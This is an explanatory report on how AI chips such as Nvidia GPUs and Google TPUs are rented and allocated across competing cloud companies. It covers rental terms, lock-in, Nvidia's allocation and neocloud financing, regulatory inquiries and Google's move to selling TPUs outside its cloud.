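# AI Chips Across Competing Clouds: Access, Lock-in, Governance and Measurement

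## How AI chips reach customers through cloud companies

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The most widely used accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Amazon has a family called Trainium. Companies that develop AI often do not own the chips they use. According to estimates in *AI Chip Owners*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, the developers OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, which install the chips in data centres and rent them out over the internet.

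Hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners (here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, and all of them except Meta run a cloud business. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, are smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. A chip has multi-cloud availability when two or more competing clouds offer it. Such a chip is often still hard to get and hard to switch away from, partly because of how engineers use it and partly because of the terms on which clouds rent it out.

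### Why training needs one large cluster

A large language model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes a little at a time. The parameters and the working data around them exceed the memory of any single chip, so engineers split the job across many chips that "advance in lockstep", in the words of *Agora* (2026), a paper on training models over the internet. In each step, every chip computes its share and the chips exchange results. The next step cannot begin until the slowest chip has finished and the slowest message has arrived, so faster chips sit idle.

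*An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) distinguishes four ways of splitting the work among chips, each of which loads the links differently. Tensor parallelism divides a single layer among several chips, which must swap partial results so often that engineers normally keep them in a small group joined by the fastest links. Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers to different groups of chips. Data parallelism trains copies of the model on different text and averages their corrections. Expert parallelism spreads the specialised sub-networks in some models across chips. Large runs combine these methods across tens of thousands of accelerators.

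Communication between GPUs slows with distance, even inside one company's network. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) describes how Meta joined more than 100,000 GPUs in neighbouring buildings. Compared with two GPUs in the same rack, the delay between GPUs was 7 times higher across racks in one zone of a building, 15 times higher across zones and 30 times higher across buildings. The chips in a zone could also send 2.8 times as much data as the links between zones could carry. That ratio was 7 on the network Meta had used for its earlier Llama 3 models. Meta controlled the whole network and wrote its own communication software for it, advantages that a customer renting a thousand chips from each of ten clouds does not have.

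The problem also appears well below Meta's scale. Engineers training Apertus, an open language model, on the Swiss supercomputer Alps used up to 4,096 GPUs. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that communication became the main bottleneck, ahead of raw chip speed, once the software was correct and stable. Hardware also fails often in large training runs. Meta's Llama 3 405B run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs and memory caused most of them, and network switches and cables caused 35.

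This is why the term frontier compute, meaning accelerators as the leading AI developers use them, covers the fast links as well as the number of chips. The need to train at a single site comes from present engineering and may weaken. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the part that cloud companies could play in regulating AI, qualified the point with the phrase "with current technologies", and *Agora* is an attempt to train without a central cluster. Running a finished model, called inference, already works much better across distant sites, since separate user requests can go to separate places. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes large AI labs that use its network to connect inference systems across several clouds. Developers can therefore combine chips in rival clouds for inference, but mostly not for a single training run.

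### From the designer to the customer

Nvidia designs its chips but outsources their manufacture. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Review* (2026), Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung make the wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits. Nvidia buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. A packaging technique called CoWoS places the processor and memory side by side on one base. Contract manufacturers, including Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron, assemble and test the products. Many then go to server makers and distributors, which sell complete machines to the clouds. The unit of sale has grown, and Nvidia's Blackwell generation comes as a liquid-cooled rack system of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

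Chips can take months to reach customers after leaving the factory. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia and its rivals often record a sale when a server assembler takes delivery. Installation then adds weeks or months. In May 2025, CoreWeave estimated that about three months passed between delivery and its first income. By the end of that year, it said income began "within weeks" of delivery. When chips are scarce, sellers must also decide which customers receive them, how many and when. This decision is called allocation. Nvidia allocates chips to the clouds, and the clouds allocate them to their customers. Nvidia also places orders that it cannot cancel, and sometimes pays deposits, to secure its place with its own suppliers.

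Nvidia's GPUs are merchant chips, meaning Nvidia sells them to any cloud company or data-centre owner it chooses to supply. In August 2026 Nvidia reported that racks of its newest generation, Vera Rubin, were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, which compete for customers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Nvidia "the only platform that runs in every cloud" in the company's results announcement that May (Nvidia, 2026). This is a seller's claim about where the chips run, and it doesn't show how many a given customer can rent.

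TPUs and Trainium began as in-house chips, which a cloud company designs for use only in its own data centres. Outside suppliers are still involved (Google gets its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom), but customers can rent the chip from only one cloud company. The two models also overlap within the same companies. Nvidia lists Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon and Microsoft as competitors, and all three also buy its GPUs for their clouds. In-house chips can also be sold to outside customers. Epoch AI records a plan by Anthropic to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

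### Ways to rent

On-demand rental requires the least commitment, since the customer pays by the second and can stop at any time. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, recommends it for development, prototypes and inference with unpredictable traffic. According to AWS's *Manage accelerated compute for AI/ML workloads on Amazon EKS*, on-demand capacity is available immediately only "when capacity exists".

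Spot rental lets customers use a cloud company's spare machines. AWS offers discounts of up to 90% and can take a machine back with two minutes' notice. Google Cloud offers discounts of up to 91% and can take a machine back at any time. Spot rental suits jobs that save their progress and can restart, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight.

Customers usually reserve capacity for work that must run on a known date or must never stop. A company with a live product can hold machines in a particular AWS location without a long commitment, but it pays for them whether or not it uses them. For a planned training run, AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* lets a customer book machines placed close together, up to eight weeks ahead and for up to six months. The limit is 64 machines in one block and 256 across all blocks on a given date. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant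 start times and extensions* (2024) equates 64 machines with 512 GPUs or 1,024 Trainium chips, so the overall limit is 2,048 GPUs or 4,096 Trainium chips. The GPU limit is half the number used in the Apertus run and about 2% of the number in a cluster of the size Meta described.

Google Cloud's rental options depend on the type of work. It offers on-demand rental for what it calls general GPUs, which are meant for small jobs. For "clustered" GPUs, packed densely for training, it offers reservations, spot machines and a queue for jobs of up to seven days. Its A4X and A4X Max machines, which are built around Nvidia's rack-scale systems, are available only through a reservation for a future date. According to Google Cloud's *Choose a consumption option*, customers who request such a reservation have very high assurance of getting the machines "if Google Cloud approves" the request.

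Beyond these self-service products, cloud companies negotiate contracts that run for years. CoreWeave's customers generally sign take-or-pay contracts, committing to a fixed amount of capacity and paying for it even if the chips stand idle. At the end of 2025, its committed contracts averaged about five years, and its backlog, the contracted revenue not yet earned, was $66.8 billion. CoreWeave also sells by the hour, but it borrows to build data centres mainly on the strength of the long contracts, so it has good reason to build for customers who can sign one.

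The largest customers use whole sites. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 GPU, which Epoch AI calculates from each chip's peak rate of low-precision arithmetic. Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100e, for its own models, but in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year.

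Students and start-ups testing an idea tend to rent chips on demand or at spot prices, firms that need to keep a product running tend to reserve capacity, and the leading AI developers tend to sign multi-year contracts or lease a whole data centre. A cloud can serve all of them with the same model of chip, listed under the same name in its catalogue.

### Four meanings of access

To say that a customer "has access" to a chip can mean four different things, and a chip can offer one without the others.

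The weakest form of availability is that a cloud lists the chip. Listings vary by place. AWS takes reservations for its large Trainium2 machine in one region, Ohio, and for its eight-GPU H100 machine in twelve locations. Listings can also overstate supply. Microsoft rents some of its computing capacity from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers, so two companies may be offering the same chips.

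Getting the chips in quantity is harder. AWS often sets a new account's GPU quota to zero, so the customer must request an increase before launching any GPU machines. A customer with enough quota can still get an "insufficient instance capacity" error, which AWS says means it does not have enough on-demand machines free at that moment.

Many clouds can offer the same GPU without any of them having enough free for a large job. Suppose, for example, that ten clouds each own 10,000 of the same GPU, with 9,000 committed to multi-year contracts and 1,000 left for other customers. A university group that wants 4,096 linked GPUs for two months could not get them from any of the ten, even though the clouds have 10,000 free between them. Someone who wants eight GPUs for an afternoon could go to any of them. Real clouds can add capacity and customers can wait, but with GPU rents rising by around 30%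 in 2026, waiting could mean paying more.

Access can also include the freedom to switch clouds or chips. Lock-in occurs when the money, time and software rewriting needed to switch keep a customer with its current cloud or chip. Programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, run on all Nvidia GPUs, so a customer who changes clouds can keep using the same kind of chip and much of its code. It must still move its data, and a cloud may charge an egress fee to transfer it out. CoreWeave advertises a programme to reduce or remove such fees for customers who move. A customer using an in-house chip that only its maker rents out must give up the chip when it leaves that cloud. Contracts can also make leaving harder, since take-or-pay terms commit customers for years and AWS does not let them cancel a Capacity Block.

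Cloud companies can see some of what their customers do and can refuse to serve them. *Governing Through the Cloud* assigns these companies four possible roles, as securers of models and data, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Clouds already collect usage data for billing. The paper argues that, with further techniques, they could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one at scale, and measure how much computing it uses. They could also check customers' identities, as banks must under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, and cut off those that break the law. The paper offers this as a conceptual model and leaves open which parts are workable.

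This kind of control is weaker when chips are available on several clouds. A customer refused by one cloud can apply to another, and if a customer spreads its work over several clouds, each sees only part of it. But far fewer companies sell frontier compute than there are banks, so each refusal is a bigger setback for a customer who needs it.

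## Nvidia's GPUs, sold to rival cloud companies

Competing clouds start selling each new generation of Nvidia GPU at different times, and their terms for the stages of a release are easy to confuse. An announcement is a promise to offer the chip. A preview lets chosen customers try it. General availability means the cloud sells the chip on its normal terms, though a buyer may still have to call a salesperson and wait.

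### From H100 to Vera Rubin

Nvidia unveiled the H100 in 2022, and it became the standard chip for training large models in the boom that followed ChatGPT. CoreWeave made it generally available in March 2023. That month Oracle had limited availability, Microsoft was running a private preview on its Azure cloud, and AWS had only said that its H100 machines were coming. AWS made the chip generally available in July, Azure in August and Google Cloud in September.

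Blackwell, the next generation, comes in two main forms. The B200 and later B300 are eight-GPU servers, much like the earlier H100 machines. The GB200 and later GB300 are the 72-GPU racks, which are harder to install. CoreWeave made GB200 racks generally available in February 2025, the same month Google Cloud opened a preview. Microsoft launched its version in March, and Oracle had installed thousands of Blackwell GPUs by the end of April. AWS released B200 servers on 15 May and GB200 racks on 9 July, according to AWS News Feed's *New Amazon EC2 P6e-GB200 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs* (2025). Nvidia describes Google Cloud as the first cloud provider to offer both the B200 and the GB200, which is consistent with CoreWeave's earlier general release of the GB200 racks alone.

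AWS offered limited access to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at launch. It sold the GB200 racks at one site, in Dallas, through its advance-booking product. The B300 servers followed in November 2025 in a single region, Oregon, and AWS directed customers who wanted on-demand reservations to their account managers (*Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available*, 2025). A month later, AWS announced that the newer GB300 racks were generally available and referred interested customers to a sales representative (*Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, 2025). In late August 2026, it was still adding regions for the B300, in Hyderabad and São Paulo (AWS, 2026).

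Vera Rubin followed a similar path. In March 2026 Google Cloud (2026) called its support for the new racks "upcoming", and in April it announced the A5X machines that would contain them. Oracle and CoreWeave were among the first to receive racks for testing in June, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 stigao u Oracle i CoreWeave* (2026), a Serbian news item. CoreWeave and Nvidia had validated the design by the end of that month, according to *Computing architecture redefined* (Albertson, 2026). The first customer, Cognition, which makes the AI software engineer Devin, started up a cluster at CoreWeave in early September, according to *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026).

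CoreWeave began offering the racks on 30 September, with hundreds of Rubin GPUs spread over several regions, according to Mynavi News' *NVIDIA次世代GPU「Rubin」動作開始* (2026). Other customers were to get access through an early-access programme, according to TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 su CoreWeave*. Cognition measured up to 4.8 times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per GPU as on GB200 racks, but it tested its own coding model, so other customers may see a smaller gain.

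In August, Nvidia listed Azure among the clouds with running Vera Rubin racks. On 19 November, Salvator (2026), in *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs*, still described the two companies as "expanding access" to them. AWS announced general availability of Vera Rubin on 1 December, at its re:Invent conference. Its P7 family includes a 72-GPU rack system with 2.3 times the GPU computing power of the GB300 version, according to Buck (2026), in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*. A smaller P7 machine has 2.6 times the GPU computing power of the B300 server. AiSeek's *AWS makes Vera Rubin UltraServers generally available* (2026), a machine-written summary and therefore weak evidence, places the racks only in Northern Virginia and the smaller machines only in Oregon, both sold through advance booking.

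| Cloud | H100 | Blackwell racks (GB200) | Vera Rubin racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | General sale, March 2023 | General sale, February 2025 | On offer from 30 September 2026; early access for most customers |
| AWS | General sale, July 2023 | On sale at one site, July 2025 | General sale, 1 December 2026 |
| Azure | Preview, March 2023; general sale, August 2023 | Launched March 2025 | Running by August 2026; access expanding in November |
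| Google Cloud | General sale, September 2023 | Preview, February 2025 | Announced April 2026; running by August |
| Oracle | Limited availability, March 2023 | Installed by April 2025 | In testing, June 2026; running by August |

CoreWeave was ahead of AWS each time, by about four months with the H100, five with the GB200 and two with Vera Rubin. The dates could mean that Nvidia shipped to CoreWeave sooner, or that CoreWeave installs AI chips faster because it does little else.

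### Two million more GPUs for AWS

AWS said in March 2026 that it would add more than a million Nvidia GPUs, starting that year. It has since announced two million more for 2027 and 2028, which Amazon attributes to higher demand than it expected. StorageReview's *AWS and NVIDIA to Deploy 2 Million More GPUs in 2027–2028* lists Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra chips in the new order. AWS and Nvidia also plan to build secure facilities with 100,000 GPUs for classified US government work.

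AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told the re:Invent audience that the company already had "the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). He also said that AWS installs an AI chip every 14 seconds. Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, calculated that this is more than 6,000 chips a day, or over two million a year, and that the new Nvidia order comes to about 2,700 a day. If AWS installed chips at Garman's rate for two years, the order would make up a little under half of them. Trainium chips and GPUs from earlier orders would presumably account for the rest, though Garman gave no breakdown.

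A count of GPUs understates the growth in computing power, because it counts a Rubin chip the same as a less powerful Blackwell chip. It also doesn't show how many of the chips an ordinary customer could rent. According to UDN's *AWS自研新晶片效能增10倍 2年內部署200萬顆輝達GPU* (2026), Garman said customers' most common question about GPUs is whether AWS can supply more.

### How Nvidia decides who gets chips

Nvidia does not publish its rules for allocating scarce chips. Most of what outsiders know comes from analysts, and the best-known claims date from the H100 shortage. In ITPro's *Will Nvidia's AI dominance shake up the public cloud ‘big three’?*, the consultant Jay Goldberg said that limited supply had let Nvidia ration its chips. Dylan Patel, chief analyst at SemiAnalysis, said that Nvidia gave Azure, Google Cloud, CoreWeave, Equinix and Lambda priority for the first H100s. He said AWS did not get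 priority because it would not adopt Nvidia's networking technology or host Nvidia's own cloud service.

Patel's list includes two hyperscalers, which suggests that Nvidia rewarded cooperation regardless of a cloud's size. The release dates don't show whether he was right. AWS made the H100 generally available before Azure and Google Cloud did, but a cloud can make a chip generally available while having very few of them.

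AWS has since made some concessions to Nvidia. In late 2023 it agreed to host Nvidia's cloud service. It now offers racks in which NVLink, Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip connection, joins 72 GPUs, though it still uses its own network between machines. Amazon is also building NVLink technology into future Trainium chips.

A stronger version of the claim is that Nvidia favours neoclouds in order to limit the hyperscalers. Nvidia has an obvious motive, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design chips that could replace Nvidia's, while a typical neocloud designs none. CoreWeave's early access to each generation fits this theory. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) also wrote in a July 2026 SemiAnalysis article, *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, that Nvidia supports neoclouds partly to have more buyers than a few hyperscalers with rival chips. Patel also works at SemiAnalysis,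 so this article and Patel's account are not independent.

Nvidia's sales volumes suggest that if it is holding the hyperscalers back, it is doing so only slightly, perhaps in who gets the first racks of a new generation. Hyperscalers account for roughly half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and AWS alone has ordered more than three million GPUs. The Stack's *Unsatisfied with AWS’s choice of 850+ EC2 instances types?* recounts that Nvidia's executives boasted in May 2026 that a single Microsoft site held hundreds of thousands of Blackwell GPUs.

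Nvidia's own explanation, which Jensen Huang gave investors in February 2024, is that it tries to allocate chips fairly and avoids shipping them to a customer whose data centre isn't ready. The readiness rule is sensible for racks that need liquid cooling and a lot of power, and it could by itself favour a neocloud with an empty, powered building over a larger company still waiting for one. But it doesn't determine which of two ready customers goes first. Nvidia can also influence who is ready, because it now helps some neoclouds get buildings.

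### What competition authorities have asked

Nvidia disclosed in its annual report for the year to January 2024 that regulators in the EU, the UK and China had asked about its GPU sales and its efforts to allocate supply. It added that France's competition authority had collected information about graphics cards and cloud services. A request for information is an early step and does not mean that a regulator has found wrongdoing.

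The French competition authority went further in public than other regulators on Nvidia's dealings with cloud companies. In a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, it listed supply restrictions, unfair contract terms and discrimination among the risks in the chip market. It also expressed concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in AI-focused clouds such as CoreWeave. In July, Reuters reported that the authority was preparing charges against Nvidia.

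In 2024, the press reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia penalised buyers who also used rivals' chips. Nvidia denied receiving a subpoena and said it won customers on merit. By the end of 2025, no competition authority in the US, France, the EU or the UK had brought a public case over Nvidia's allocation of GPUs.

China's case has gone further, but it concerns a different promise. Chinese regulators approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on conditions that included supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. They opened an investigation in December 2024. In September 2025 they announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's competition law, and said they would continue to investigate.

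An investigator would need Nvidia's order records to show that it had allocated chips unfairly. The investigator would have to know who ordered what, when each buyer's site was ready and who received chips ahead of their turn, but outsiders see only the launch dates.

### How Nvidia finances neoclouds

A neocloud needs money, customers and data-centre space, and has trouble getting any one of them without the other two. Lenders want a signed customer, and customers want evidence that the neocloud can pay for the equipment. Data-centre owners want both before they sign a lease. The usual solution has been a five-year contract with a hyperscaler, whose credit rating reassures the other parties. Nvidia offers several alternatives.

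Nvidia can buy shares in the cloud companies that use its GPUs. It invested $100 million in CoreWeave in 2023 and another $2 billion in January 2026. The cash helps a neocloud pay deposits and borrow more, and the neocloud then spends much of the borrowed money on Nvidia's equipment.

Nvidia can also promise to rent capacity. CoreWeave disclosed in a September 2025 filing that Nvidia had placed an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Until April 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity covered by the order that CoreWeave fails to sell to others. Nvidia also rents from clouds for its own research, and by late October 2025 its commitments under all its multi-year cloud agreements totaled $26 billion.

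A backstop is a guarantee that Nvidia will pay if the neocloud cannot. In autumn 2025, Nvidia reported that it had guaranteed one partner's data-centre lease. Nvidia could owe up to $860 million, a limit that shrinks over ten years. The partner had put $470 million in escrow, which reduced Nvidia's risk.

By mid-2026 Nvidia had turned the idea into a programme, which Nishball and colleagues explain using their own example prices. Nvidia typically guarantees a neocloud a minimum rent for six years and takes a share of whatever the neocloud earns above that minimum. In their example, the guarantee is $3.68 per GPU per hour in the first year and averages $2.36 over the six years. The neocloud rents out its GB300 chips on one-year contracts at $6.75 an hour and keeps the first $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the remaining $3.07, or $1.23, which leaves the neocloud with $5.52.

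The lender bases its loan on the bad case, in which the neocloud finds no other customers and Nvidia pays the minimum. It wants cash in that case to be at least 1.3 times the debt payments, which usually allows a loan of 70–80% of the equipment's value. In that case the neocloud's owners would roughly break even or lose a little, but the lender would get its money back. A neocloud that did find customers would earn an annual return of about 25% in the example, compared with 41% without the backstop. The higher figure is mostly theoretical, since few lenders would finance a cluster rented out for a year at a time without the guarantee.

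SemiAnalysis sells price data and advice to lenders in this market, so it gains if the market grows. Its example illustrates how the deal works, but actual contracts will differ.

The argument that backstops widen access is based on the terms neoclouds offered without them. By July 2026, according to Nishball and colleagues, only a few neoclouds still rented for one year, and some of those wanted full payment in advance. Companies that run finished models for others were unwilling to commit for longer than a year. Start-ups often had to accept fewer GPUs than they needed, a different GPU model, or a start date far in the future. A neocloud with a guaranteed minimum can afford to rent for months to customers with no credit rating, and Nvidia wants it to.

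The case against backstops is that they leave a neocloud dependent on Nvidia in several ways. Nvidia sells it the chips, guarantees its income, takes part of the rent it collects, may own some of its shares and decides when it gets the next generation of chips. A neocloud thinking of adding a rival's chips could lose a lot if Nvidia objects, even if no contract forbids the purchase.

The guarantees also link the neoclouds' finances to each other. At the example's average price, a six-year backstop on 10,000 GPUs commits Nvidia to about $1.24 billion. Nvidia would pay only part of that if rents dipped, since it could use the chips or rent them out itself. But if rents fell across the market, many neoclouds would claim on their guarantees at once, probably while Nvidia's own sales were falling.

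A start-up that needs 500 GPUs for six months benefits immediately and has little reason to worry about the neoclouds' shared dependence on Nvidia. That dependence matters more to regulators, and to large customers that spread their work over several neoclouds to reduce risk.

### Whether more outlets mean more chips

Suppose Nvidia can deliver 100,000 GPUs in some period, no matter who buys them. Two AI labs each want 50,000 linked GPUs, and 600 smaller customers want 100 each. Together they want 160,000, which is 60,000 more than Nvidia can deliver.

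If Nvidia sells 50,000 chips to each of two hyperscalers, both labs can get their clusters and the smaller customers get nothing. If it instead sells 50,000 to one hyperscaler and 5,000 to each of ten neoclouds, one lab gets its cluster, 500 smaller customers get their chips, and the other lab is left without a cluster of the size it wanted. Selling through the neoclouds moves half of the chips from a lab to small customers, which may be a good thing, but the total supply is the same and demand still exceeds it by 60,000.

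Contract terms change too. The lab would probably have signed for several years, while some neoclouds might rent by the month. Rival sellers can also compete on price. CoreWeave claims that a three-year GB200 deployment costs up to 65% less with it than with the big clouds, but 65% is the maximum saving it claims, and it made the comparison itself.

Spreading chips across more clouds makes outages smaller and more frequent, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the average loss. Suppose 100,000 chips are spread across clouds that each have a 2% chance per year of a failure that takes all their chips offline for a while. With two equal clouds, there is about a 4% chance of losing at least half the chips at some point in the year. If ten small clouds with 5,000 chips each replace one of the two, that chance falls to about 2%, but there is about an 18% chance that at least one small cloud fails.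 The average loss is 2,000 chips a year in both cases.

A customer with all its work in one small cloud still faces a 2% risk, so only customers that can split their work between clouds are safer than before. If the neoclouds are less reliable than the hyperscaler, with a 4% failure rate, the average loss rises to 3,000 chips. These calculations assume that clouds fail independently, which is doubtful for companies that share a chip supplier and a guarantor.

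All of this assumes that chip production sets the limit, which is not always true. SemiAnalysis thinks the bottleneck was data-centre space in 2025 and chip production in early 2026, and that finance was becoming a major obstacle by mid-2026. If Nvidia could make 100,000 GPUs but the hyperscalers had the money and buildings for only 85,000, backstopped neoclouds could put the other 15,000 to work, so more outlets would mean more chips in use.

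There is little sign that the market had reached that point by the end of 2026. When the AWS order was announced, Huang said demand was "running ahead of every forecast", and a seller with that much demand can usually find another buyer for a chip that an unfinanced neocloud cannot afford. The argument from finance is mainly a forecast that hyperscalers will run out of room to borrow or to guarantee other companies' debts. Until they do, Nvidia's support for neoclouds mostly changes who gets the chips. The same is true of AWS's two million GPUs, because they leave fewer for other clouds unless Nvidia's suppliers make more.

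## Google's TPUs, from rental in one cloud to sale outside it

Google began using TPUs in its own data centres in 2016 and opened them to cloud customers in 2018 (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025, *TPUv7*). For years afterwards, anyone else who wanted a TPU had to rent it from Google Cloud. By the end of 2026, Google was also selling whole TPU machines to other companies, and two more clouds had promised to rent out TPUs starting in 2027.

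Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that a large outside customer could use Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, for up to 30% less per hour than Nvidia's GB200, with about 10% lower peak speed. But Google was short of buildings with enough power to house the chips, and signing a first contract with a new data-centre owner could take it up to three years.

### Why most neoclouds said no

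Neoclouds already had powered buildings full of AI chips. In 2025 Google talked to several of them, including CoreWeave and Crusoe, about installing TPUs next to their GPUs. Most of those talks came to nothing, according to The Information, a technology news site. At an event in spring 2026, executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda told its reporter that they had no plans to adopt TPUs soon.

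Marc Boroditsky, the chief revenue officer of Nebius, said 99% of the demand he sees is for Nvidia GPUs. The few customers who ask about TPUs are often former Google employees. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave argued that even if Nvidia's share of demand fell from 99% to 90%, a company would still find it hard to choose anything else for its next dollar or megawatt. He added that the biggest TPU users (Google, Anthropic and Meta) are also among the biggest GPU buyers. Lambda's finance chief, Chuck Fisher, expressed his company's loyalty to Nvidia by saying "We bleed green", a reference to Nvidia's brand colour.

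The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because a company that rents out only GPUs hears mostly from people who want GPUs. A customer who wanted TPUs would have gone straight to Google Cloud. Nvidia is also the main supplier of all three companies, a key investor and in some cases a large customer. Patel and colleagues expected neoclouds to have to choose between hosting TPUs and securing allocations of Nvidia's newest chips.

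It is hard to tell from outside which reason counted for more. A neocloud with a signed tenant for its TPUs would not need to care how many other customers want them, so if CoreWeave or Crusoe turned down an offer like that, worry about Nvidia is the likelier explanation. But the terms Google offered them are not public. Google has kept trying, and The Information reported that in 2026 it pitched TPUs to Nscale, another neocloud with Nvidia as an investor.

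### Google guarantees the rent

Google turned to Fluidstack, a new neocloud, to house TPUs for Anthropic, which was buying some TPU machines and renting others in Google Cloud. In the plan that Patel and colleagues describe, two bitcoin-mining companies, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, provide the buildings and power. Fluidstack installs, cables and tests the machines and does hands-on repairs, so Anthropic doesn't have to manage physical servers.

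A young company like Fluidstack has trouble leasing data centres. Owners usually want a lease of 15 years or more and need about eight years to recover their costs, but a cluster of AI chips is useful for only four or five. Even if Fluidstack's customer pays for five full years, the owner is still about three years short of breaking even and depends on Fluidstack to find the next tenant. Google removed much of that risk by promising to pay the rent if Fluidstack cannot, and it also guaranteed some of the debt behind the sites.

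The most that Google could owe under its data-centre guarantees rose from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $43.8 billion at the end of June 2026, according to *GOOG 10 Q Q2 2026* (2026), Alphabet's quarterly report to US regulators. The guarantees run for up to 15 years and shrink as the companies they cover pay their bills. Alphabet valued the liability at $815 million in June, about 2% of the maximum, so it evidently thinks large payments are unlikely. The totals cover data-centre guarantees in general, and some of the sites may be unrelated to TPUs for outside customers.

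Google could limit its losses from a default by taking over the lease and either using the building itself or subletting it. A company short of power might welcome the site. In a general slump in demand for AI computing, however, Google would inherit buildings that neither it nor anyone else wanted.

Nvidia's programme for neoclouds guarantees a minimum income from the chips. Google's guarantees protect landlords and lenders instead, which works well for a site with one known tenant. A neocloud hoping to rent TPUs to many small customers would still bear the risk of attracting too few.

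### From Meta's rental to the first sales

In February 2026 Meta reportedly agreed to a multibillion-dollar deal to rent TPUs from Google Cloud to train and run its next language models. It was also discussing buying millions of TPUs for its own data centres but had not reached an agreement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information based on anonymous sources. Under the rental deal, Google remained the only seller of TPUs.

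In April, Google announced TPU sales outside its cloud. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said Google would begin delivering TPUs to a "select group of customers" in their own data centres. He cited growing demand from AI labs, financial firms and users of high-performance computing. Google Cloud's backlog had nearly doubled in three months to $462 billion. It already included hardware orders, but most of it came from ordinary cloud contracts.

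In May the investment company Blackstone announced a joint venture with Google to rent out TPUs, and committed an initial $5 billion. Blackstone holds the majority stake, according to Jander in *Google and Blackstone to Create TPU Cloud Service*. Google supplies the TPUs, the software and some services. Benjamin Treynor Sloss, who spent more than two decades at Google, runs the venture.

The venture took the name Crux AI in September. It plans to have data centres with 500 megawatts of electrical capacity running in 2027, and eventually 2,000 megawatts. According to iXBT's *Google и Blackstone запустили Crux AI* (2026), the venture will build its own sites and also use ready-built ones, space in shared data centres and partners' projects.

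Google delivered its first TPU systems to customers' data centres between April and June. It did not name the buyers, according to Network World's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. Chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi expected the vast majority of revenue from the existing contracts to come in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*.

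On 27 October Oracle said it would offer TPUs in its cloud during 2027, the first hyperscaler other than Google to do so. The next day Google reported that Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue had risen 103% in a year to $30.7 billion, and called TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to the growth, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*.

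Alphabet doesn't publish its revenue or profit margin from TPUs, Reuters reported. In August Morgan Stanley forecast that Google would sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPUs in the second half of 2026, 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 and 4.2 in 2028, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*. The bank expected revenue of $84 billion for 2027, or about $26 billion per gigawatt.

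At that price, 0.3 gigawatts would bring in about $8 billion. Google expected to sell more in the fourth quarter than in the third, so the third quarter's share would be under $4 billion, or less than 13% of Google Cloud's revenue. Google Cloud would then have grown at least 75% without any system sales, which is consistent with chief executive Thomas Kurian's remark that growth was very strong even without them.

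### What a buyer gets and what Google keeps

Google sells TPUs as working installations, because the chips are designed to run in large groups. Up to 9,216 Ironwood TPUs can work together over Google's own fast links. Alphabet says a system sale consists of hardware, software, installation, support and extended warranties. Kurian also lists storage, optical networking and compilers, which translate a model's code into instructions for the chip. Some contracts contain options that Alphabet accounts for as a right to return the equipment.

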